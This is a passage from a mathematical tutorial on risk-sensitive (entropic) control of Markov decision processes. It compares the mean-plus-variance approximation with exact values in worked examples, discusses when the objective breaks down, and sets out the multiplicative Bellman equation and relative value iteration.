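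The Poisson equation also gives a second proof of the expansion, without any limit in T. Let h_λ be the solution of the multiplicative equation, which sets J_λ + h_λ(i) equal to c_i plus the entropic risk measure of h_λ in the next state. For small λ that risk measure is close to the expected value of h_λ in the next state plus λ/2 times its variance. Now average both sides over the stationary distribution. The mean of h_λ over the present state equals its mean over the next state, so these terms cancel and leave

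J_λ = μ + (λ/2) × (average one-step variance of h_λ) + terms of order λ².

Kontoyiannis and Meyn prove in general that h_λ approaches a solution h of the additive equation as λ goes to 0. Under the sticky policy, for example, h_λ(B) − h_λ(A) is 2.75 at λ = 1, 4.86 at λ = 0.1 and 5 in the limit. The average one-step variance of h is σ², because it is the variance of the surprise, the difference between h at the next state and its expected value given the current state.

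### When the long-run variance is smaller

In the two-state example, the long-run variance is never below the one-period variance, because an expensive period never makes the next one cheaper. In the manufacturer's problem, however, a week with a $6,000 replacement leaves a new machine, so the next week is cheap. Solving the Poisson equation for the four policies gives the following figures, with variances in millions of squared dollars.

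| Policy | Average cost per week | One-week variance | Long-run variance σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace in 3 | $1,923 | 3.76 | 1.96 |
| Overhaul in 2, replace in 3 | $1,667 | 2.89 | 1.05 |
| Replace in 2 and 3 | $1,727 | 4.20 | 1.18 |
| Replace in 1, 2 and 3 | $3,000 | 9.00 | 0 |

The last policy has the largest one-week variance but no long-run variance. A new machine is always in condition 1, 2 or 3 a week later, and the manufacturer then replaces it. The weekly cost therefore alternates between $0 and $6,000, so a two-year budget has no uncertainty. Kontoyiannis and Meyn show that σ² is 0 only if the excess cost over any stretch of time is determined by the states at its start and end.

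A risk-averse manufacturer still has no reason to choose that policy. In the worst case that can persist under the overhaul policy, every new machine fails within a week, which also means a replacement every second week and an average cost of $3,000 a week. J_λ for the overhaul policy therefore stays below $3,000 at any risk factor. For small λ, the overhaul policy also beats the other two because its mean and long-run variance are both lower. With a risk factor of 0.1 per thousand dollars, variance adds about $52 a week to its average cost, compared with $98 for replacing only in condition 3.

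These figures treat the $1,000 and $3,000 for defective products as fixed amounts. If those amounts vary from week to week independently of the machine's later condition, their variance adds to σ².

### Names and measurement

The literature uses several names for σ². Statisticians usually call it the asymptotic variance, and Agrawal and colleagues mention the name "time average variance constant". The term "long-run variance" is ambiguous, because *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014) uses it for the variance of single-period rewards under the stationary distribution, on the ground that the frequencies of states and actions determine variability. That variance is 0.25 for both the switching and the sticky policy. Agrawal and colleagues argue that σ² is the natural measure of risk instead.

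Someone who doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate σ² from a record of costs. A common method, batch means, cuts the record into long blocks, computes the average cost of each block and multiplies the variance of these averages by the block length. The blocks must be long enough to contain whole spells of high and low cost, because short blocks miss the covariances, as the sticky policy's 0.45 at T = 2 does. There must also be enough blocks to estimate a variance. Longer blocks mean fewer of them, so the method's mean squared error shrinks only like n^(−2/3) in the length n of the record. Agrawal and colleagues estimate h and σ² together from a single run, with an update after each period that takes constant time and memory, and prove that their error shrinks like 1/n.

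### The approximation against the exact value

With μ = 0.5 for both policies, the approximation is 0.5 + 0.125λ for switching and 0.5 + 1.125λ for sticky.

| Risk factor λ | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, approximate | 0.5025 | 0.5125 | 0.5250 | 0.5625 | 0.6250 |
| Switching, exact | 0.5025 | 0.5125 | 0.5250 | 0.5619 | 0.6201 |
| Sticky, approximate | 0.5225 | 0.6125 | 0.7250 | 1.0625 | 1.6250 |
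| Sticky, exact | 0.5225 | 0.6073 | 0.6920 | 0.8253 | 0.9017 |

For the switching policy, the approximation is within 1% of the true value even at λ = 1. For the sticky policy, it is slightly too high at λ = 0.1 and exceeds 1 from about λ = 0.44, although no period can cost more than 1. At λ = 1 it is 1.625, while the true value is 0.902. The same λ is small for one policy and large for the other because its effect depends on the size of the swings in total cost, which are larger under the sticky policy because of its long spells.

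The value 1.625 is the exact answer to a different problem, in which costs are normally distributed. If the total cost Z is normal with mean m and variance s², then log E[exp(λZ)] is exactly λm + λ²s²/2 for all λ, because every cumulant after the second is zero. Suppose the cost per period has mean 0.5, and each period's deviation from that mean is 0.8 times the previous deviation plus independent normal noise with variance 0.09. This process has a one-period variance of 0.25 and the same autocovariances as the sticky policy, so σ² is again 2.25, and its J_λ at λ = 1 is exactly 1.625. Unlike the sticky policy's cost, a normal cost can run far above 1 for a long time.

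The central limit theorem does not close this gap. Over a long horizon, it implies that the total cost of the sticky policy is approximately normal, but only for deviations from Tμ that grow like the square root of T. At a fixed λ, the exponential puts most of its weight on outcomes whose deviation grows in proportion to T, where the normal approximation fails.

The derivative of log ρ with respect to λ is the average cost per period when each outcome is weighted by its probability times exp(λ × total cost), so it shows which cost levels carry the most weight. For the sticky policy, this average is 0.705 at λ = 0.1, close to the 0.725 for the normal process. At λ = 1, the sticky policy's average is 0.989, which means that almost every period is spent in state B under this weighting, while the normal process gives an impossible value of 2.75.

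### What the third cumulant adds

The next term of the expansion, (λ²/6)κ₃, accounts for skewness. Two systems can have the same mean and long-run variance while one has occasional stretches of very high cost and the other has occasional stretches of very low cost. A risk-averse decision maker should prefer the second, but the mean-plus-variance formula gives both the same value.

The simplest example uses independent costs. In one system, each cost is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so σ² = 0.09 and κ₃ = 0.072. In the other, each cost is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which gives the same σ² but κ₃ = −0.072. The table shows how much J_λ exceeds the average cost at λ = 1.

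| | Variance term only | With the third cumulant | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare high costs | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.0586 |
| Rare low costs | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.0347 |

When costs depend on each other over time, κ₃ also collects the joint movements of two and three periods. Let F_t be the cost in period t minus μ. Kontoyiannis and Meyn give the formula

κ₃ = E[F_0³] + 3 Σ_{k≠0} E[F_0²F_k] + 6 Σ_{j,k≥1} E[F_0F_jF_{j+k}],

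with expectations under the stationary distribution. Rare but long expensive spells make all three parts positive, so the variance term understates what they cost a risk-averse decision maker. In *Risk-Sensitive and Mean Variance Optimality in Markov Decision Processes*, Sladký (2013) makes the corresponding point about optimal policies: the conditions for optimality under the exponential criterion involve the higher moments of the total reward as well as its mean.

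In the two-state example, κ₃ is zero because swapping A and B turns a total cost of Z into T − Z and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The first correction therefore comes from the fourth cumulant. For the sticky policy it is about −5.67λ³, which lowers the approximation at λ = 0.1 from 0.6125 to 0.6068, much closer to the exact 0.6073. More terms would improve it further at this λ, but not at λ = 1, because the two eigenvalues of the sticky policy's tilted matrix meet at λ ≈ ±0.22i, which limits the convergence of the power series around 0 to |λ| up to about 0.22. For larger real λ, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse, even though J_λ is smooth there.

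### Paying for steadiness

So far the switching policy has been at least as good as the sticky one at every λ ≥ 0, because their average costs are equal. Now give the sticky policy a rebate of 0.05 per period, perhaps because changing state less often saves on set-up work. The rebate is a constant, so it lowers J_λ by exactly 0.05 whatever λ is. The approximate values become

0.45 + 1.125λ for sticky and 0.5 + 0.125λ for switching.

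A risk-neutral decision maker chooses the sticky policy and saves 10% on average. The approximate values of the two policies cross at λ = 0.05, close to the exact crossing at 0.0507. A decision maker with a larger risk factor gives up the rebate to avoid the long spells. At λ = 0.1, for example, the exact value is 0.557 for the sticky policy with the rebate and 0.512 for switching.

The same calculation works for any two policies when one has the lower mean and the other the lower long-run variance. The risk factor at which a decision maker should change from one to the other is approximately

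λ* = 2 × (difference in average cost)/(difference in long-run variance),

as long as λ* is small enough for the approximation to hold for both policies. Using the one-period variances instead would put zero in the denominator here, and would lead to the conclusion that no degree of risk aversion justifies giving up the rebate.

The formula can also be solved for the rebate that would make a decision maker with risk factor λ indifferent between the policies. That rebate is (λ/2) × (2.25 − 0.25), or λ per period. At λ = 0.1 the formula gives 0.1, and the exact figure is 0.095. At λ = 1 it gives 1, enough to cover the cost of a system that never leaves state B, but the exact figure is 0.28.

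## When does the approximation, or the objective itself, fail?

The mean-plus-variance formula can be far off, as it was for the sticky policy at λ = 1. We can check the formula against an exact answer for a two-state chain, but often not for larger systems, so a bound on how far J_λ can be from the average cost is useful.

### Bounds for costs in a fixed range

Hoeffding's lemma is a standard inequality for random variables that stay within a fixed range. If a random cost Z always lies in an interval of length r, then for every λ

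0 ≤ log E[exp(λZ)] − λE[Z] ≤ λ²r²/8.

The left inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. For the right one, the second derivative of log E[exp(λZ)] in λ is the variance of Z after each outcome's probability is reweighted in proportion to exp(λZ). A variable confined to an interval of length r has variance at most r²/4, the variance of a fair coin flip between the two ends. Integrating this twice gives the bound.

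If each period's cost lies between 0 and 1, the total over T periods lies in an interval of length T. Hoeffding's lemma then implies that the entropic risk measure per period exceeds the expected cost per period by at most λT/8. At λ = 0.1 and T = 100 this bound is 1.25, which is useless because the cost never exceeds 1. The bound can't be much better without further assumptions about the chain. For example, if a fair coin flip puts the chain permanently in a state with cost 0 or a state with cost 1, the variance term alone is λT/8.

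A useful bound therefore has to rely on the influence of the chain's past fading over time. Stettner (2024), in *Stability of long run functionals with respect to stationary Markov controls*, assumes that the probability of moving into any given set of states differs by at most Δ < 1 between any two current states. For the sticky policy, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. He also assumes that, after some fixed number of steps, the probabilities of being in any given set from two different starting states have a bounded ratio. For the sticky policy, this ratio is at most 9 after one step. Under these conditions, the multiplicative Poisson equation has a solution h_λ whose largest and smallest values differ by at most a constant D that is the same for all stationary policies and all small λ.

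Stettner then applies Hoeffding's lemma to a block of n periods instead of the whole horizon.

1. Applying the Poisson equation n times expresses J_λ through the certain equivalent of the block's total cost, with corrections for the values of h_λ at the start and end. Dropping these corrections changes the cost per period by at most 2D/n.

2. Hoeffding's lemma puts the block's certain equivalent per period within nλ/8 of its expected cost per period.

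3. Because the chain mixes, the expected cost per period over the block is within 1/(n(1 − Δ)) of the long-run average μ.

Together these steps give

|J_λ − μ| ≤ 2D/n + nλ/8 + 1/(n(1 − Δ)).

If λ goes to 0 while n stays fixed, the middle term disappears. Letting n grow afterwards removes the other two. J_λ therefore converges to μ at the same rate for all stationary policies. The bound is loose, however. For the sticky policy, D is 5, and at λ = 0.001 the best block length is about 346 periods, which gives a bound of 0.087, while the true gap is 0.0011. Stettner (2025), in *Long run control of nonhomogeneous Markov processes*, extends the block argument to chains whose transition probabilities change over time.

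The surprises from the additive Poisson equation give a tighter bound. Apart from two bounded terms, Z_T − Tμ is a sum of surprises, each with mean zero given the past. Let s be the difference between the largest and smallest values of the solution h. Given the past, each surprise lies in an interval of length s, so by Hoeffding's lemma each period multiplies the expectation of the exponential by at most exp(λ²s²/8). Hence

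0 ≤ J_λ − μ ≤ λs²/8 for every λ > 0.

For the switching policy, s is 1 and the bound λ/8 equals the variance term. For the sticky policy, s is 5 and the bound is 3.125λ, compared with a variance term of 1.125λ. This bound is also uniform, because Stettner's mixing condition implies that s is at most 1/(1 − Δ).

### Unbounded costs

Hoeffding's lemma has nothing to offer when a cost has no upper limit. A simple example is the diffusion

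dX = −X dt + dW,

in which X might be the deviation of some setting from its target. The term −X dt pulls the deviation back toward 0, more strongly the larger it is, and the random noise W keeps pushing it away. The cost rate is X². In the long run X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2, so the average cost is 1/2. du Buisson and Touchette (2022), in *Dynamical large deviations of linear diffusions*, solve the general version with many dimensions and any quadratic cost. With one dimension the calculation is short.

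Let u(x, T) be E[exp(λ × total cost up to T)] when the diffusion starts at x. The continuous-time counterpart of multiplying by the tilted matrix is the equation

∂u/∂T = ½ ∂²u/∂x² − x ∂u/∂x + λx²u, with u = 1 at T = 0.

Trying u = exp(A(T)x² + B(T)) and matching the terms with and without x² gives

A′ = 2A² − 2A + λ and B′ = A, with A and B both 0 at T = 0.

If λ is at most 1/2, the right-hand side of the first equation is zero at A = (1 ± √(1 − 2λ))/2. A starts at 0, rises toward the smaller of these two values and never passes it. In the long run B therefore grows at this rate, and dividing by λ gives

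J_λ = (1 − √(1 − 2λ))/(2λ).

The power series of this formula begins 1/2 + λ/4 + λ²/4, so the long-run variance is 1/2.

| Risk factor λ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus variance | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.5 + λ/4 |
| Exact J_λ | 0.528 | 0.613 | 0.691 | 1 | infinite |

When λ > 1/2, 2A² − 2A + λ is at least λ − 1/2, which is positive, so A keeps rising. The squared term makes A reach infinity in finite time, after 2.36 time units at λ = 1 and about 21 at λ = 0.51. The expected exponential therefore becomes infinite at a finite horizon.

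In *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps*, Arapostathis and Biswas (2019) call it "breakdown" when J_λ is infinite at some values of the risk factor. They link whether breakdown occurs to whether the eigenvalue problem that determines J_λ has a finite principal eigenvalue, the counterpart of the largest eigenvalue of a tilted matrix.

To keep the diffusion near a high level x for a time t, the noise has to cancel the pull toward 0, which happens with probability about exp(−x²t/2). Staying there adds x²t to the cost, which multiplies the path's weight in the expectation by exp(λx²t). The product of the probability and the weight is about exp((λ − 1/2)x²t), so the threshold is λ = 1/2. Below it, the product shrinks as x increases, and extreme levels contribute little. Above it, the product grows without limit, and increasingly extreme and unlikely paths dominate the expectation.

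The distribution of the total cost shows the same balance. By du Buisson and Touchette's method, the probability that the average cost over a long time T exceeds a level a above 1/2 shrinks like exp(−T(2a − 1)²/(8a)). For large a the exponent is close to −aT/2, so each extra unit of total cost multiplies the probability by about e^(−1/2) and the exponential weight by e^λ. Once λ exceeds 1/2, the weight therefore grows faster than the probability shrinks.

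J_λ can be finite even when costs are unbounded. For example, the tail of a normally distributed cost falls off faster than any exponential, so J_λ is finite for every λ. But if repair bills are independent and exceed z with probability 1/z³ for every z above 1, J_λ is infinite for every λ > 0. The mean-plus-variance formula still gives a finite value, 1.5 + 0.375λ, because the bills have mean 1.5 and variance 0.75.

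The mean and variance remain finite at breakdown, so the approximation does not reveal it. The approximation is too low for the diffusion, giving a cost of 0.75 at λ = 1, whereas it was too high for the sticky policy. In a controlled linear system, the breakdown threshold depends on the controller, which connects breakdown to worst-case control.

### Costs in states that the system leaves for good

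The average cost does not depend on costs incurred before the system settles down, but J_λ may. Suppose a state costs 1 per period. At the end of each period, the system stays there with probability p = 0.9 and otherwise moves permanently to a state that costs nothing. The expected total cost is 10. The average cost and the long-run variance are both 0, so the approximation is 0 for every λ.

The tilted matrix has the rows (pe^λ, (1 − p)e^λ) and (0, 1). It is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries pe^λ and 1. If the system starts in the costly state, the larger one determines the growth of E[exp(λ × total cost)], and

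J_λ = max(0, 1 + (log p)/λ).

The approximation is exact up to λ = −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Beyond that, J_λ rises to 0.473 at λ = 0.2 and 0.895 at λ = 1. J_λ has a corner at 0.105, which can't happen in an irreducible finite chain, where J_λ is analytic. All derivatives of J_λ at λ = 0 are zero, so adding more cumulants would not capture the rise.

The value at λ = 1 comes from the path on which the system never leaves the costly state, just as the path that never leaves state B gave the sticky system its value of 0.895. A decision maker with this criterion would accept a cost of almost 0.9 per period forever to avoid one that lasts ten periods on average, a trade hardly anyone would make.

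This is also a form of breakdown. The tail probability of the total cost over all time shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each extra unit of cost, so the entropic risk measure of that total is infinite from λ = 0.105 on. Each period costs at most 1, so J_λ stays finite and rises above 0 instead.

Brau-Rojas, Cavazos-Cadena and Fernandez-Gaucherand (1998), in *Controlled Markov chains with risk-sensitive criteria*, gave early examples of how fixed policies on finite chains differ from the risk-neutral case when the chain isn't irreducible. Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández add a third state to the two above. It costs 2 per period, and the system leaves it with probability 1 − p². Above the threshold, J_λ is twice as large from this state as from the one that costs 1. The three starting states then have different values, although the system ends up in the free state with probability one from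 each. Exactly at the threshold, J_λ is 0 everywhere, but the multiplicative Poisson equation has no solution. The exponential of the excess cost before reaching the free state has an infinite expectation, so the formula for the eigenvector fails.

In a finite chain with λ > 0, each group of mutually reachable states has a value calculated from its part of the tilted matrix, and J_λ is the largest of these values among the groups the system can reach from its starting state. Biswas and Borkar report that J_λ does not depend on the starting state, whatever the costs, if the chain has only one group of states in which it can end up and is certain to arrive there within some fixed number of steps. The example fails the second requirement because a stay in the costly state can last any number of periods. If the system had to leave within ten periods, J_λ would be 0 for every λ.

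### A jump at zero

Each such costly state has its own threshold, −log p. If there are finitely many of these states, J_λ is 0 for every λ below the lowest threshold. If there are infinitely many, the thresholds can get arbitrarily close to 0, and then no positive λ is small enough.

Suppose the first period is free and the system then enters state i with probability 1/2^i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. State i costs 1 per period. Each period, the system stays there with probability p_i = 1 − 1/i and otherwise moves to the free state for good, so its expected stay is i periods. The total cost over all time has mean 2 and variance 6, so the average cost and the long-run variance are both 0.

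But for any i above 1, the system enters state i and stays there for the rest of the horizon with probability (1/2^i) × p_i^(T−1), up to a factor that doesn't depend on T. This path alone makes J_λ at least 1 + (log p_i)/λ. As i grows, log p_i goes to 0 and the lower bound rises to 1. No period costs more than 1, so J_λ = 1 for every λ > 0, while the average cost is 0.

The entropic risk measure per period can converge very slowly to its limit. At λ = 0.1, it doesn't reach 0.9 until the horizon is about 27,000 periods. Over a realistic horizon, the risk-averse cost of this system would be close to its mean for small λ, and J_λ is misleading because it takes T to infinity first.

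The jump can also occur in a chain that keeps returning to every state. If the free state in this example sends the system back into the costly states in the same random way, the chain is irreducible. The average cost is then 2/3 and the long-run variance 2/9, but J_λ is still 1 for every λ > 0. The mean-plus-variance formula, 0.667 + 0.111λ, is wrong however small λ is.

*Continuity of the optimal average cost in Markov decision chains* (Chávez-Rodríguez, Cavazos-Cadena and Cruz-Suárez, 2015) gives a more symmetric example. From a central state with cost 0, the system enters one of two branches, with cost 1 per period on one and −1 on the other. The two branches have the same probabilities, so the average cost is 0. On either branch, the chance of staying for n more periods from position x is x²/(x + n)². From the first position this is about 1/n², so n periods in a row at cost 1 contribute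 about e^(λn)/n² to the expectation. Dividing the logarithm by λn gives 1 − 2(log n)/(λn), which tends to 1. Hence J_λ is 1 for every positive λ and, by the same argument, −1 for every negative λ.

They also prove that, for bounded costs, J_λ can jump only at λ = 0. If no period's cost exceeds c in absolute value, replacing λ by another positive value ν changes the exponent λZ_T by at most |λ − ν|cT. Taking logarithms and dividing by T shows that λJ_λ changes by at most |λ − ν|c. So λJ_λ is continuous in λ, and so is J_λ, except possibly at λ = 0.

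### Conditions that rule out these failures

In all the examples with a jump, the system returns to the free or central state after a finite time on average, but no single bound on this average holds for all starting states. In the example with p_i = 1 − 1/i, the average return time from state i is i periods. The standard remedy is the simultaneous Doeblin condition, which requires some state that the system reaches within M periods on average, with the same M for every starting state and every stationary policy. Chávez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that J_λ is continuous at 0 under a somewhat more general version of this condition when costs are bounded.

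The common limit makes the probability of a long absence shrink exponentially with its length. If the average time to arrive is at most M from every state, the chance of not arriving within 2M periods is at most 1/2. The same bound applies to each further 2M periods, wherever the system is when they begin, so the chance of still being away after 2Mk periods is at most 1/2^k. For small enough λ, the exponential of the cost grows more slowly than these probabilities shrink.

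Biswas and Borkar give an explicit range. If the average time to reach the chosen state, or to return to it, is at most K periods and no cost exceeds c in absolute value, then the multiplicative Poisson equation has a bounded solution whenever

|λ| < log((K + 1)/K)/(2c(K + 1)).

For the costly state with p = 0.9, K is 10 and c is 1, and the range extends only to 0.0043, whereas the exact threshold is 0.105, so the condition is safe but very conservative. It is also hard to meet on an infinite state space, because it requires the system to return quickly from arbitrarily distant states. A long queue that shrinks by at most a few customers per period can't do that.

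A Lyapunov condition allows the return to take longer from more distant states. It uses a function V ≥ 1 that measures how far a state is from the centre of the system. Biswas and Pradhan (2021), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control of Markov Processes on Countable State Space Revisited*, require that, outside some finite set of states, the expected value of V in the next period is at most (1 − β) times its present value. For bounded costs, λ times the largest cost must be below −log(1 − β), so that V shrinks faster than the exponential of the cost can grow. In an irreducible aperiodic chain, this drift also makes the system approach its stationary distribution at a geometric rate. Kontoyiannis and Meyn proved the expansion in this setting, so the mean-plus-variance formula is correct for small λ.

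For unbounded costs, Biswas and Pradhan let the pull toward the centre increase with distance. Outside a finite set, the expected next value of V must be at most e^(−ℓ(i)) × V(i) in state i, where ℓ(i) grows without limit and outgrows λ times the cost. Adding a constant κ to cover the finite set and applying the inequality T times gives

E[exp(Σ_t (ℓ(X_t) − κ))] ≤ V(starting state).

A system with cost ℓ per period therefore has a finite risk-sensitive cost. The actual system does too, because λ times its cost per period is at most ℓ plus a constant.

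The diffusion satisfies the continuous-time version of this condition with V = exp(x²/2), which shrinks at the rate x²/2 − 1/2. This rate outgrows λx² exactly when λ is below 1/2, so here the condition covers every λ without breakdown except the endpoint λ = 1/2.

Biswas and Pradhan give the example of a queue in which a fraction θ of the waiting customers give up in each period. Let A be the number of new arrivals per period, and let each waiting customer cost 1 per period. With V = exp(g × queue length), the condition holds if E[exp(gA)] is finite and λ is below gθ. If arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, this expectation is finite for every g, so J_λ is finite at every λ. If n customers arrive together with probability 1/2^(n+1), the expectation is finite only for g below log 2, so with θ = 0.1 the condition covers λ up to 0.069. Each customer in a large batch costs about 10 in total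 before giving up, so an extra customer multiplies the weight by e^(10λ) and the probability by 1/2, and these two factors cancel at the same λ.

Anugu and Pang (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis*, relax the requirement further for diffusions. They need the drift condition to hold on only one part of the state space, provided the cost grows without limit on the rest.

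## How is the best policy found?

The eigenvalue formula gives J_λ for one policy at a time. Checking every policy is rarely possible, because a system with 20 states and 3 actions in each has about 3.5 billion stationary policies. Dynamic programming avoids this by starting from the last period of a finite horizon, where the choice is easy, and working backwards.

### The multiplicative Bellman equation

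Let c(i,a) be the cost of taking action a in state i, and P_ij(a) the probability that the system then moves to state j. Let u_T(i) be the lowest value of E[exp(λ × total cost over T periods)] that any policy can achieve starting from state i. For λ > 0, a policy that minimizes this expectation also minimizes the certain equivalent.

With T + 1 periods left, the decision maker pays c(i,a), moves to some state j and then does best by acting optimally for the remaining T periods. By the delta property, the cost already paid doesn't affect the later choices. Hence

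u_{T+1}(i) = min_a exp(λc(i,a)) × Σ_j P_ij(a) u_T(j).

Over a long horizon, we expect u_T(i) to grow like ρ^T × v_i, with one growth factor ρ for all states. Substituting this and cancelling ρ^T gives the multiplicative Bellman equation:

ρ v_i = min_a exp(λc(i,a)) × Σ_j P_ij(a) v_j.

The unknowns are the number ρ and the positive numbers v_i. If each state has only one action, this is the eigenvalue equation of the tilted matrix. Let J* = (log ρ)/λ and v_i = exp(λh_i). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

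J* + h_i = min_a [c(i,a) + (1/λ) log Σ_j P_ij(a) exp(λh_j)].

The decision maker thus judges each action by its immediate cost plus the entropic risk measure of h at the next state. For λ < 0, the minimum in the first form becomes a maximum because dividing by λ reverses the order, but the logarithmic form keeps its minimum.

### Why a solution gives an optimal policy

Suppose that ρ and v solve the equation for a finite chain. Take any policy at all, including one that looks at the whole history. Whatever action it chooses in the first period, the equation gives

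ρ v_i ≤ E[exp(λ × first cost) × v(next state)].

Applying the same inequality to v(next state), and so on for T periods, gives

ρ^T v_i ≤ E[exp(λ × total cost) × v(state after T periods)].

The last factor is at most the largest entry of v, which is fixed. When we take logarithms and divide by λT, the terms from this entry and v_i vanish in the limit, so the policy's J_λ is at least J*. For the stationary policy that picks a minimising action in each state, all the inequalities become equalities, and the smallest entry of v gives the matching upper bound. This policy therefore achieves J*, and no policy with a longer memory can do better.

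If the chain is irreducible under every stationary policy, the converse also holds, so a stationary policy is optimal only if it picks a minimising action in every state. In *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, Anugu, Pang and Sassone (2026) use this characterisation as the target of their algorithms.

The argument requires the entries of v to lie between two positive numbers. In a finite chain, any positive solution satisfies this, so we only need to show that a positive solution exists. On an infinite state space, v may grow without limit or approach zero, and the last step of the proof can then fail.

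### Existence in finite chains

For a finite chain, the equation has a solution for every λ ≠ 0 if every state can reach every other state under every stationary policy. The solution is unique once v is fixed at 1 in some reference state.

The requirement that every state can reach every other must hold under every stationary policy. In the manufacturer's problem it fails, because a policy of replacing the machine every week, even when it is new, would keep it in condition 0 forever. If we rule out replacing a new machine, six stationary policies remain, and every condition can reach every other under all of them. Biswas and Borkar also report a weaker requirement that would allow replacing a new machine. It is enough that, for any two states, some stationary policy leads from one to the other, provided λ times the range of the costs is below a threshold that depends on the model.

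When neither condition holds, the lowest achievable J_λ can depend on the starting state, and one number ρ no longer suffices. Let g(i) be the lowest value from state i. The risk-neutral theory requires g(i) to equal the smallest expected value of g in the next state. The risk-sensitive theory replaces the expected value with the largest value of g among the next states that have positive probability:

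g(i) = min_a max{g(j) : P_ij(a) > 0}.

As with a fixed policy, the reachable group of states with the highest cost determines J_λ, even if the probability of ending up there is one in a million. This condition and an inequality similar to the Bellman equation together determine the optimal values when there are finitely many actions and the simultaneous Doeblin condition holds.

### Existence in countable chains

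With infinitely many states, the Bellman equation has a bounded solution if the simultaneous Doeblin condition holds and the risk factor λ is small enough. The limit on λ is the same as for a fixed policy, except that K now bounds the average time to reach the chosen state under every stationary policy. For K = 10, λ times the largest cost must stay below about 0.0043. For the machine, the longest average time to reach condition 0 is 11 weeks, from condition 2 under the overhaul policy. With costs of up to $6,000, λ would have to stay below 0.0006 per thousand dollars. At that level, fluctuations add about 30 cents to the overhaul policy's weekly cost of $1,667. The machine doesn't need this bound because it has only four states, but for a similar system with infinitely many states, the guarantee would cover only decision makers who are almost risk-neutral.

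Larger risk factors are possible if the cost itself discourages the system from wandering off. A cost is near-monotone if, outside a finite set of states, every action costs more than J* plus some margin. A queue in which each waiting customer costs 1 per period has this property whenever J* is finite. The proofs then typically give an inequality instead of the full equation:

ρ v_i ≥ min_a exp(λc(i,a)) × Σ_j P_ij(a) v_j.

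This is enough to find an optimal policy. Under the policy that picks the minimising actions, applying the inequality T times shows that E[exp(λ × total cost) × v] is at most ρ^T v_i. Distant states cost more than J* per period, so v is no lower there than its minimum over the finite set. Dividing by that minimum bounds E[exp(λ × total cost)]. Besides a near-monotone cost, Biswas and Pradhan's version requires a finite optimal cost, a chain that keeps returning to every state under each stationary policy, and one state from which every other state is reachable in a single step. Later work removed the last requirement.

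Under a Lyapunov condition, which bounds how quickly the system returns from distant states, the cost need not be near-monotone. The Bellman equation then holds with equality, and a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it minimises the right-hand side in every state.

### The span-contraction proof

One way to prove that a solution exists is to construct it by repeating a single step. Let g assign a number to each state, and define a new function Tg by

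(Tg)(i) = min_a [λc(i,a) + log Σ_j P_ij(a) exp(g(j))].

A function g solves the Bellman equation if applying T adds the same constant, λJ*, to g in every state. The span of a function, its largest value minus its smallest, is therefore a natural measure because it ignores added constants. Di Masi and Stettner proved in 2000 that applying T repeatedly to the zero function converges in span under two assumptions. The probability of moving into any given set of states must differ by at most δ < 1 between any two state-action pairs, and δ × exp(λ × range of the costs) must be below 1.

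The second assumption keeps the iterates from spreading out. By the first assumption, the expected values of exp(g) after two different state-action pairs differ by at most δ times the range of exp(g). It follows that

exp(span of Tg) ≤ exp(λ × range of costs) × (1 − δ + δ × exp(span of g)).

The right-hand side is a straight line in exp(span of g) with slope δ × exp(λ × range of costs). If the slope is below 1, the spans stay below a fixed bound. Otherwise, the inequality gives no bound.

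T is then a contraction on functions whose spans stay below a fixed bound. For two such functions f and g, the difference between Tf and Tg in any state lies between two weighted averages of f − g, where the weights are the transition probabilities reweighted by exp(f) or exp(g). Because the spans are bounded, the reweighting can't make overlapping transition probabilities disjoint. The averages in different states therefore share some weight, and the span of Tf − Tg is smaller than that of f − g by at least a fixed factor. This factor approaches 1 as the bound on the spans grows, so T is only a local contraction.

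For the two-state system, δ is 0.8 and the costs have range 1, so the proof works for λ below −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223. At λ = 0.1 the proof bounds the spread of h by about 6.5, while the sticky policy's actual spread is 4.86. The equation has a solution for every λ here because the chain is finite, so the threshold limits only the proof.

### Diffusions

For a system that moves continuously, let L^a V be the expected rate of change of a function V of the state under action a. The Bellman equation becomes

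min_a [L^a V(x) + λc(x,a)V(x)] = λJ* V(x).

Anugu and Pang prove that this equation has exactly one positive solution with V(0) = 1. They assume that at least one stationary policy has a finite J_λ, and they use their mixed condition, in which a Lyapunov inequality holds on one part of the state space and the cost grows without limit on the rest. A stationary policy is then optimal if and only if it minimises the left-hand side almost everywhere, and no policy of any kind does better. This last result was new even for systems whose cost grows without limit everywhere.

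One example is a network with three classes of customers and two pools of servers, under heavy traffic. It isn't known whether every policy keeps such a network stable, so no Lyapunov inequality is available for the whole state space. If the cost penalizes waiting customers and idle servers, it is high wherever the total number of customers is far from the number the servers can handle. The Lyapunov inequality then only has to cover the remaining states, where the total is close to normal but the mix of classes is far from normal.

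Anugu and Pang first add to the cost a small multiple of a function that grows in every direction, so that earlier theorems apply. They then let the multiple go to zero and show that the optimal values converge. The difficult step is to show that, as the multiple shrinks, the paths that contribute most to the expected exponential of the cost don't escape to infinity.

### Relative value iteration

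The simplest algorithm repeats the finite-horizon recursion until the growth factor converges. The values would soon become too large for a computer to store, so each round divides them by the value in a reference state. The algorithm starts with v = 1 in every state, and each round has three steps.

1. For each state, compute the smallest value over all actions of exp(λc(i,a)) × Σ_j P_ij(a) v_j.
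2. Take the logarithm of the result in the reference state and divide by λ. This is the new estimate of J*.
3. Divide all the results by the one in the reference state to get the new v.

For the manufacturer's machine with λ = 1 per thousand dollars and condition 0 as the reference state, the estimates are as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
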